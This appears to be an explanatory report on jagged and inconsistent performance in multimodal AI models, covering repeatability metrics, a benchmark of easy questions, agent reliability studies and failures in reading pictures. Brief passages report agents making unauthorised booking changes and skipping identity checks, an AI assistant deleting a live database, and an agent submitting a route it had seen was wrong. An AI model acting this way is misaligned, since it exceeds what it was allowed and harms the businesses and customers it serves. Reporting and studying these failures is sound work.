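# Uneven reliability in multimodal AI models: expert work, basic errors and human review

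## What does it mean for a model to be capable but unreliable?

A multimodal model is a general-purpose AI model that takes in more than one kind of input. The best-known examples, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, accept text and images together, so a user can upload a photograph of a circuit board or a page of a contract and ask a question about it. Programmers, lawyers and doctors use these models for work that takes people years of training. The same models still fail on some questions that most people find easy, and a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong when asked again.

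The phrase "capable but unreliable" mixes two separate faults. Uneven capability, often called jaggedness, means that a model is strong on some tasks and weak on others, in a pattern unlike that of people. Unreliability means that the model can do a task but does not do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" to mean consistently correct output, not whether the service stays online, and the word has the same meaning here. It covers only honest error, not deliberate misbehaviour by models.

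### Why one question can get several answers

The model converts text into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and an image into a sequence of numerical codes, and the same network processes both together. The model then computes a probability for every token that might come next. A separate step, called decoding, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the cycle again.

Suppose a user uploads a picture of a table and asks how many mugs are on it. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and "5" a probability of 0.1, a system that always takes the most likely token will print 4 every time. Most chat services instead draw at random from the probabilities to make the writing more varied, and a draw from the unadjusted probabilities will print 5 about one time in ten. A setting called temperature changes how often less likely tokens are drawn, without changing the model.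 *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) explains that temperature changes only how widely the system explores probabilities that the model has already produced. A long answer involves hundreds of these draws, and each one affects what follows, so one unlikely token near the start can lead to a different conclusion.

Setting the temperature to zero often fails to make a model's answers repeatable, even though the model then always picks the most likely token. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, Horace He asked an openly available model to tell him about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as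 "New York City", and the responses differed more after that.

The cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total slightly. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the total is enough to change which one the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) documents the same effect when one question runs on different types or numbers of chips. Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the result, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of that method took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

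Variation in a model's answers does harm when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. If a model says once that Feynman was born in Queens and another time that he was born in New York City, both answers are true, so the difference doesn't make the model unreliable. Perfect repeatability wouldn't make a model reliable either, because it could give the same wrong answer every time.

Small changes to a question can also make a model answer wrongly. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, gives an example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small kiwis still count, so the total is 190. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with this sort of irrelevant detail than on the originals. Engineers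 call a model robust if its answers hold up under such changes, and consistent if they hold up when the same question is repeated.

### One try, any try, every try

Researchers usually compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Three ways of scoring the same answers give very different pictures:

- pass@1 is the share of tasks that the model gets right on a single try.
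- pass@k is the share that it gets right at least once in k tries.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share that it gets right on every one of k tries.

If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and every try is independent, its pass@1 is 97%. With four tries, the chance that all four are right is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, and the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.03⁴, or more than 99.9999%. The 97% figure is realistic, since the five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested on easy questions scored between 96% and 98% on a single try.

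The example assumes that the model is equally likely to miss any question. A second model might always answer the same 97 questions out of 100 correctly and always miss the other three. Its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 would all be 97%. This model has a gap in capability, which users can work around once they learn where it is. The first model can answer every question, but any given answer might be wrong. Both models have the same single-try score, and the main reason for running each question several times is to distinguish them.

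Real models fall between these extremes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to score Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one try each and 70.2% with 100 tries. Its chance of success on a single try varied widely between problems. For three that the paper prints as examples, it was 90%, 17% and 0.5%. If it had been 28.8% for every problem, Codex would have solved practically all of them within 100 tries.

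For code, pass@k is a sensible measure because a programmer can run tests and keep whichever attempt works. Without tests, much of the benefit disappears. A further-trained version of Codex wrote at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems when given 100 tries at each, but when Chen and colleagues picked one attempt per problem by the model's average token probability, only 44.5% worked. Someone asking a medical or legal question generally gets one answer and has no test to run on it.

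With customer service in mind, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k. Their benchmark tests agents, meaning models that act through software tools over many steps. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a shop's or an airline's database and makes changes such as refunds, and the scoring program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Both measures come from the same runs. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, then for that task

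pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Four successes in five attempts give a pass^2 of 6/10, or 60%, because six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain no failure. The pass@2 is 100%, since no pair consists of two failures. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on one try, but only about 25% on all eight tries. If it had the same 61% chance of success on every task, the second figure would be about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power). It was higher because the model succeeded reliably on some tasks and only about half the time on others. Researchers therefore can't calculate pass^k, the rate of success on all k tries, from a model's average score and have to measure it by repeating the tasks.

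In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two agent benchmarks. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but the combined reliability score rose only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Consistency here means predictability, so an agent that fails a task all five times gets the same full marks as one that always succeeds. The two benchmarks also cover only a small part of the work that agents do.

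Pass rates don't measure whether a model gives any warning of its mistakes. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that claims 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its stated confidence can't help a user decide which answers to check. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) groups both measures under predictability. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had improved on only one of their two benchmarks.

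### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

Long before today's models, researchers noticed that the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly be made to see and move as well as "a one-year-old". He thought this was because evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. The idea became known as Moravec's paradox.

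Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputes Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks easy for people are hard for computers and vice versa. In Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has ever tested the claim, and that it reflects which tasks researchers choose to talk about. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, and the tasks left over are bound to show an inverse pattern. Narayanan also points out that object recognition was a standard example of the paradox until computers abruptly got better at it around 2012.

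This criticism seems right if the paradox is taken as a general law. The individual failures are still real, but a list of easy questions that models miss gives little evidence of how common such questions are in ordinary use.

The word "jagged" came from an experiment on how AI affects the productivity and quality of professional work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, was a working paper in September 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2026. It describes a frontier: AI easily does the tasks inside it, while others that look about equally difficult lie outside. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solved complex mathematical problems but failed to say which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Within minutes Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, pointed to the earlier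 wording, and Karpathy replied that he might have come across it. Their exchange is reproduced in *Phrase*, a message by O'Toole (2026) to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

The two phrases have slightly different meanings. The 2023 paper was about tasks that look alike to workers, who therefore cannot tell which ones fall within the frontier. Karpathy meant the contrast between success at very hard tasks and failure at trivial ones, which is now the more common use. For instance, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* illustrates jagged intelligence with a Google system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a test of reading analog clocks, on which the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. The report does not say that the same model produced both results, so they show unevenness across the field more clearly than within any one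 system.

### Putting a number on unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure it within one system. The difficulty is that scores on different tests come in different units. Their solution is to express each score as a distance from the human average, using the spread of human scores as the yardstick:

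z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score on a task, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of human scores. A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. Because a model can be vastly better than people at some tasks, they clip z at a limit, for example 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores across all N tasks:

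J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where z̄ is the average of those z-scores. A J of 0 means that the model stands at the same distance from people on every task. It may be far better than people throughout, or far worse.

Their example uses two successive Google models and two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

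| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in roughly the top 3% of contestants in mathematics and the bottom 16% of people in visual reasoning. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores, so it is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model did better on both tests, and its performance was more even because it improved more in visual reasoning, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker.

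Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to support much more. A different pair of tests might have shown the newer model becoming more jagged. The researchers discuss three ways to choose a fuller set (human cognitive abilities, practical skills, or the tasks people use AI for) and expect different readers to want different ones.

The choice of human baseline matters about as much. In the example, the mathematics baseline comes from contest entrants and the visual one from a broader group. Using ordinary adults as the baseline for AIME would raise the models' z-scores, because they would score far lower than contest entrants. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score reached the limit of 3, its J would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 without any change in the model. The tests' maximum scores also distort J. A model with perfect marks on both tests would still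 have a J of 0.47, because its z-scores would be about 2.50 and 1.57.

People are uneven too, although the index treats the average person as perfectly smooth. Someone one standard deviation above the mean in mathematics and one below it in visual puzzles has a J of 1.0, slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. To call a model unusually jagged, one would want to know the typical J of individual people on the same tasks, which the worked example does not give. The example also compares models and people working without tools, although both normally have at least a calculator.

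Finally, J is built from average scores, so the two imaginary models above would have identical z-scores on that test, even though one has a small risk of error on every question and the other always fails the same three. J can show which subjects a model is weak in, but finding out whether it is reliable in its strong subjects requires repeated runs.

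## Do models that can answer an easy question get it right every time?

The best models nearly always do, and their remaining mistakes fall mostly on a small group of questions. The clearest evidence comes from Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 simple questions that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the 18 models tested. It was right on 97.8% of single tries. When it had to be right on every repeat and every variant of a question, it passed 92.4% of the time, while the weakest model passed 18.6% of the time.

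### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

Kelly and colleagues started with social-media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They added examples from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning exams to build a trial set of 500 questions, then sorted the skills involved into 23 narrow types. These include simple arithmetic and following an instruction that goes against how a model usually responds, such as a ban on a common word.

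They wrote new questions for each type, so that the questions could not have been in any model's training data. Each question, called a seed, had to test a single skill and pass three yes-or-no checks: the task is easy to explain, an ordinary person can do it with common sense or by looking at the picture, and a failure by a leading model would seem absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong. Of the 321 seeds that qualified, the finished exam uses 136, in 20 categories.

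Each seed question has three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The exam has 136 of these four-question families. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 families include pictures and the other 57 are text only. DeepMind published 112 of the questions and keeps the other 432 private so that companies can't train their models on them.

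One of the public questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them (four). Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order (green, yellow, white, blue, blue). Models from several companies failed these questions. Neither needs any special knowledge, but both take several steps. For the sign, a model has to read five words, find the third letter in each and name its colour, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. If a model handled each word correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole answer right only about 95% of the time.

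To pass a family, a model must answer each of the family's four questions correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. Kelly and colleagues call this score family pass^4. Faisal writes that DeepMind ran every question six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The usual way to get a four-try score from six runs is the pass^k formula with n = 6 and k = 4. Under that formula, a question answered correctly in five of six runs earns C(5,4)/C(6,4) = 5/15, or one-third of the credit, because only five of the fifteen possible sets of four runs leave out the wrong answer.

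This score is strict. A model with a 90% chance of getting each answer right, independently, would pass 18.5% of families, almost exactly the lowest result in the study. Even weak models could solve nearly every family at least once, with twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic doing so for 98.5% to 100% of families. The top five models all solved every family at least once, but on the strict score they averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored below that range, at 73.7%.

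Under the strict score, a model passes a family of questions only if it gives 16 right answers out of 16. The best model failed about one in thirteen families, while its error rate per answer was 2.2%, or about one in 45. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, writes that about one in thirteen easy questions trips up even the best model, which is easy to misread as the error rate per answer. Small differences in rank mean little because, with only 136 families, a score near 92% has a sampling error of up to about 4.5 points either way.

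### The mistakes cluster

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶), but it passed 92.4%. None of the five leaders was right on more than 97.8% of single tries, so independent errors would have limited each of them to about 70% at most. All five passed at least 80.5%.

One set of 16 answers for each of the 136 families makes 2,176 answers. At GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2%, about 48 of them are wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, about 41 families would contain at least one. Instead, they fell in about ten families, where the model got roughly 29% of its answers wrong.

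That figure could mean that the model fails one variant every time and answers the other three perfectly, or that it answers all four inconsistently. The family score is practically the same in both cases. A perfect score for solving each family at least once doesn't distinguish them either, if one right answer to any variant counts as solving the family.

Asking again doesn't help when the model always gets a question wrong, but if its answers vary, asking three times and taking the majority answer helps a little. If the model has a 71% chance of answering each question in the ten bad families correctly and is always right elsewhere, the majority vote would cut its overall error rate from 2.2% to about 1.5%. If the same errors were spread evenly over the whole exam, the vote would cut the rate to 0.14%.

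Clustering also makes it harder to predict how often a model will complete a long task. Rojas points out that a model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most jobs with many steps, because small risks add up. At 97% per step, with independent errors, the chance of a flawless run drops below half at 23 steps. On a real task, the model may do better or worse, depending on whether the task includes the kind of step it gets wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns against multiplying success rates in this way when several agents run on the same model, since they tend to fail together. One agent's approval of another's answer is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

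### Extra reasoning helps less with pictures

Mistakes in reading pictures made up 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. Since 58% of the questions include a picture, models got picture questions wrong at about twice the rate of text questions, or more if some of the non-visual mistakes were also on picture questions.

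Many recent models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a setting controls how much of this they do. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved results far less on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks. This is probably because a model can use the extra reasoning to recheck a sum or a rule, but that doesn't help much if it misread the picture at the start. An exam score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting. Rojas notes that the rankings can change as companies adjust how much computing their models use for each answer.

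The models were also not allowed to run code. A chatbot that can write a short program to count letters, or to crop and enlarge part of a photograph, might do better on some of these questions. DeepMind reasonably wanted to test the model and not the software around it, but people mostly use the two together.

### The questions are not a sample of ordinary ones

The main objection to the exam is how Kelly and colleagues chose its seed questions. In May and June 2026, they gave each candidate question four times to each of five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong.

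A hypothetical example shows how much such a filter can raise the average error rate. Suppose models have an error rate of 0.1% on 900 of 1,000 easy questions and 10% on the other 100, for an average of 1.1%. The filter would keep about 18 of the 900 easier questions and 88 of the 100 harder ones. The average error rate on the questions it keeps is 8.3%, even though the models are the same.

The error rate on ordinary easy questions should therefore be lower than the exam's scores imply, but the exam doesn't measure how much lower. The exam also started from mistakes that people had found striking enough to post online, which is another reason to expect a lower rate on ordinary questions.

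Kelly and colleagues explain that the filter removes saturated tasks, which models no longer fail. A question that every model always gets right can't distinguish between models. That is a good reason to filter if the aim is to compare models or track them from year to year, but it means the exam can't be used to estimate how often users will meet such failures. DeepMind is running a public contest until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. The winning entries will probably shape future versions of the exam, which would continue the same selection.

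The filter puts newer models at somewhat less of a disadvantage. GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models were not on the panel, so nobody chose the questions because those models had failed them. Some seeds were probably also included by chance. Even if each model errs only 1% of the time on a question, there is an 18% chance of at least one wrong answer in 20.

OpenAI's models took the first two places in the ranking, but the make-up of the panel may have helped them. Four of the panel's five models came from Google and Anthropic, so the exam may contain more questions that those companies' models get wrong than questions that OpenAI's get wrong. That would have favored OpenAI if new models share their predecessors' weaknesses.

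People did less well on the exam than the title suggests. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, Faisal reports. GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% is seven points higher. The comparison is rough, because the human figure appears to cover only the seeds, while the model's covers all 544 questions. But the selection of seeds favoured the raters. A seed was included only if at least three out of four independent raters answered it correctly and at least one model missed it.

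On this evidence, the leading models are at least as accurate as people on simple questions, even on questions chosen because models fail them. The raters' single-try average can't fairly be compared with a family score, because people who are right 90.8% of the time would pass only 21% of families if their errors were independent.

### Repeating whole jobs

Humanity's First Exam tests one reply to one question. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents, which have many more chances to go wrong, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench covers customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

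Accuracy was clearly higher on the 26 valid tasks than on the full set, and the agents' stated confidence matched their results better. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so some of the unreliability measured on benchmarks comes from errors in the benchmarks themselves.

The study's framework comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as several separate properties.

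| Dimension | Meaning for an agent | How the study tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It gets the same result each time | Five identical runs of every task |
| Robustness | It copes with changes that should make no difference | Five rewordings of each task, faults injected with a probability of 20%, and altered data formats |
| Predictability | Its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail | The agent rated its own confidence after each task |
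| Safety | It seldom breaks rules, and does little harm when it does | A language model checked the record of each task for violations |

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so that any variation would come from sources such as rounding rather than random sampling. Users can't choose the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran on default settings.

For each task, the consistency of the outcome is

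(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task that an agent solves four times in five has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6², or 0.36. Three successes in five score 0.04, and five score 1. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. (An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, which readers spotted.)

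Because the formula treats success and failure alike, an agent's consistency score can fall as the agent improves. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now solves it four times in five has become much more useful, but its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0.36. Some of the slow progress in consistency may be due to tasks that agents once never solved and now solve sometimes, but not yet always.

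Five runs is also a small sample, which makes agents look a little more consistent than they are. If an agent has exactly even odds of succeeding at a task, its true consistency is 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and are sometimes lopsided by chance.

### What improved and what did not

Outcome consistency was low across all 15 models, and newer models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but carry them out in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, so a company could not be sure what a job would cost. Larger models were often less consistent than small ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, so its runs can differ in more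 ways.

In robustness tests, most agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, or when the data arrived in a different format. Surprisingly, rewording the instructions caused more trouble. The effect varied widely between models, although the latest ones generally did modestly better. Failed tools may be easier to handle partly because they produce an error message, so the agent can try again, whereas an agent that misunderstands reworded instructions gets no such warning. The injected faults may also have been too mild, and the researchers say they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

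The robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 60% to 54% after rewording scores 0.9. Because the score uses only overall accuracy, an agent that stays at 60% scores 1 even if it now fails some tasks it used to solve and solves others it used to fail.

Predictability improved only in part. Much of the improvement was in calibration, where Claude models did especially well. The overall measure of predictability is the Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so higher scores are better. If an agent's stated confidence is 90%, the squared difference is 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

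To measure discrimination, the researchers paired every successful task with every failed one and counted how often the model was more confident on the successful task. Guessing would give 50%. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it got worse in some of the newest models.

On τ-bench, the most recent models also had markedly fewer rule violations than older ones. The study covered unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong payments, skipped identity checks and cases in which a customer talked the agent out of company policy. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind in every model.

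Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their combined reliability score, which is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They calculate safety as 1 minus the rate of violations multiplied by their average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, while one that does something disastrous in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. This safety score ranks the second agent higher, so it is a poor guide for anyone worried about rare disasters, such as when Replit's AI assistant deleted a company's live database.

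The combined score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes, such as how difficult each benchmark is. They tested agents on each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might have changed the results. Running the agents at zero temperature may have made them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. A language model judged the safety violations, and it can make mistakes.

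Reliability seems to have lagged behind accuracy for these agents on these tasks, though the consistency formula probably exaggerates the lag. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the five models DeepMind used to choose its questions. The study didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it can't show whether these newer models are more consistent at long tasks.

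## What do models miss in pictures that people see at once?

Most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam came from misreading pictures, and five other tests from 2026 show these errors in more detail. Models do worst when they have to count many similar objects, judge depth in a flat picture or recognise a shape spread across a whole scene. On simpler questions about photographs, the best models do at least as well as people.

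### From pixels to tokens

LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model from 2023, handles a picture in five steps:

1. Software shrinks the picture to 336 by 336 pixels.
2. It cuts the result into a grid of square patches, each 14 pixels wide. That makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches.
3. A network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of about a thousand numbers, and adds a code for the patch's place in the grid. The vectors then pass through many layers, where each one picks up information from the others. A patch of brown fur can end up with a vector that reflects the dog around it.
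4. A small second network converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words.
5. The language model reads these 576 image tokens together with the question and writes its answer.

Newer models follow broadly the same plan with more pixels and more tokens, although companies publish few details of their latest ones.

A model can lose detail in the first step, when it shrinks the picture. Shrinking a square photograph from 3,360 pixels wide to 336 leaves a 20-pixel letter only 2 pixels tall, and no later step can recover the letter. Many newer models first cut a large picture into tiles and encode each tile separately. This keeps more detail but may split an object between two tiles.

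*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how losing image detail affects one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Cutting its image tokens from 1,280 to 16 lowered its accuracy on two-option questions from 88% to 76%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model could still answer many of the questions from a very coarse version of the picture.

The language model receives position as codes too. The encoder adds some, and the language model adds its own for each token's place in the sequence. The sequence runs through the picture row by row, and some newer models also mark each token's row and column. The model must work out from these codes whether two lines cross or which of two cars is further left. Counting is harder still, because no token holds the number of objects. One mug may cover thirty patches, and three distant birds may share a single patch. The model has to combine the patches into objects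 and keep track of which ones it has already counted.

People take in only part of a picture at a time, but they can look again. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Exam for Active Observers* that current models encode the picture once, as a fixed set of tokens. A model can shift its attention among those tokens as it reasons, but to get detail they don't contain, it needs a tool that crops and enlarges the original.

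### Counting, tracing and comparing

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called ActiveVision from tasks that should take more than one look to solve, such as counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial view, following a rope through a tangle, or finding the strokes that differ between two panels. It has 17 tasks with five items each, 85 items in all. A program drew each puzzle, so the researchers knew the exact answer, and an image generator then made the drawing look like a photograph.

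Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved nine items (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved three. These scores date from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Models left a larger share of objects out of their counts as the number of objects grew. On three tasks that required listing points or regions along a path, most answers went wrong within the first step or two. When models compared panels, they tended to report no difference. On two of the comparison tasks, GPT-5.5 at its three highest reasoning settings missed every real difference and never reported one that wasn't there.

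*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, run in November, of eight models on 2,876 questions covering 21 visual abilities. A model got credit if any one of three answers was right (pass@3). GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.6%. The same model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The models did worst at counting, where the top score was GPT-6 Astra's 27.5%.

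Models seem to have become much better at tracing lines since July. GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of HumanSightBench's line-tracing questions, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28%. There are only 25 of these questions, and they may be easier than ActiveVision's tangles, but the result suggests that the July scores may be out of date. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was strong at visual reasoning and 3D perception across 55 computer-vision benchmarks. Several of its scores approached or reached the available reference levels, but it fell further short of them in precise geometry and specialised fine detail.

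HumanSightBench has no average human score. Instead, three reviewers had to answer each question correctly on their own, with a minute per question and permission to zoom in. Su and colleagues then removed questions that models already answered reliably, but didn't say which models they used or what cutoff they set. As with Humanity's First Exam, the scores therefore can't show how often models fail on everyday pictures. Some questions would also take people more than a glance, such as the printed example whose correct answer is 106 rings.

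### Expected answers and missed clues

Another printed example shows a jagged speech bubble containing the meaningless word "cirto". Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered three times each, and all 12 answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout". In a third example, a fox's head faces the viewer but its eyes point left. The models answered all 12 times that it was looking at the viewer. In both cases the models gave the answer the rest of the picture suggested. Su and colleagues caution that a few examples can't show how common such errors are or what causes them.

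Models also struggle to see shapes hidden in a larger scene. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to blend words and animals into ordinary-looking scenes, so that a viewer had to notice the overall shape as well as the objects that formed it. People found 80% of the hidden animals in a small sample, while none of 11 models found more than 5.0%. For single hidden words, people found 82.9% and no model found more than 8.4%. The models usually described the style of the animal scenes correctly but missed the animal. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

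Models often miss what a picture implies but doesn't show directly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 tasks of this kind, using photographs and silent video clips. One task is to judge whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another is to explain why someone stopped running after a bus. The researchers rejected any question that a sharp close-up would answer. People scored 93.1%, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Without the pictures, its score fell to 6.6%, so most of its right answers depended on seeing them.

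Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53%, the model had misread something visible, such as which way a person was facing. In 41%, it had failed to infer something the picture only implied, often because it overlooked a decisive clue. Faulty logic accounted for 5%. For 21 of the 25 models, the hardest questions were about people's intentions, roles and relationships.

### Which mistakes tools can fix

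Enlarging part of a picture might help a model find a clue it overlooked. Guo and colleagues tested this on 388 of their tasks by running four models inside Claude Code or Codex, programs that let a model write code, crop images and inspect the results. Failures fell by about a fifth, from 944 to 759.

| Cause of failure | Without tools | With tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a decisive clue | 154 | 110 | −29% |
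| Misjudged size or fit | 137 | 105 | −23% |
| Misjudged which way something faced | 117 | 93 | −21% |
| Mistook an object, a person or a role | 181 | 147 | −19% |
| Took overlap in the picture for alignment in depth | 102 | 101 | −1% |

Errors about depth hardly changed. A model may conclude that a car is touching a lamp post far behind it because the two touch in the photograph. Guo and colleagues say that zooming in on a flat image can't recover its lost depth. That can't be the full explanation, because people saw only the same flat images and answered 94.9% of the questions on physical and spatial logic correctly. Shadows, perspective and the usual sizes of things give people enough information to judge depth.

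Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% in Claude Code, but it took a median of 72 steps per question. The best result with tools was 59.3%, from GPT-6 Astra in Codex. In some runs, the model started with a correct reading and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

On ActiveVision, tools made a bigger difference. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, and the two other agents reached 37.6% and 24.7%. Comparing shapes was fairly easy to program, but tracing a path through a realistic picture was not. The agents also failed to notice when their own programs went wrong, which limits how much tools can make up for weak vision. In one maze, a program classified a shadowed hedge as a path and drew a route through it. The agent inspected the drawing and submitted the route anyway.

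### People make visual mistakes too

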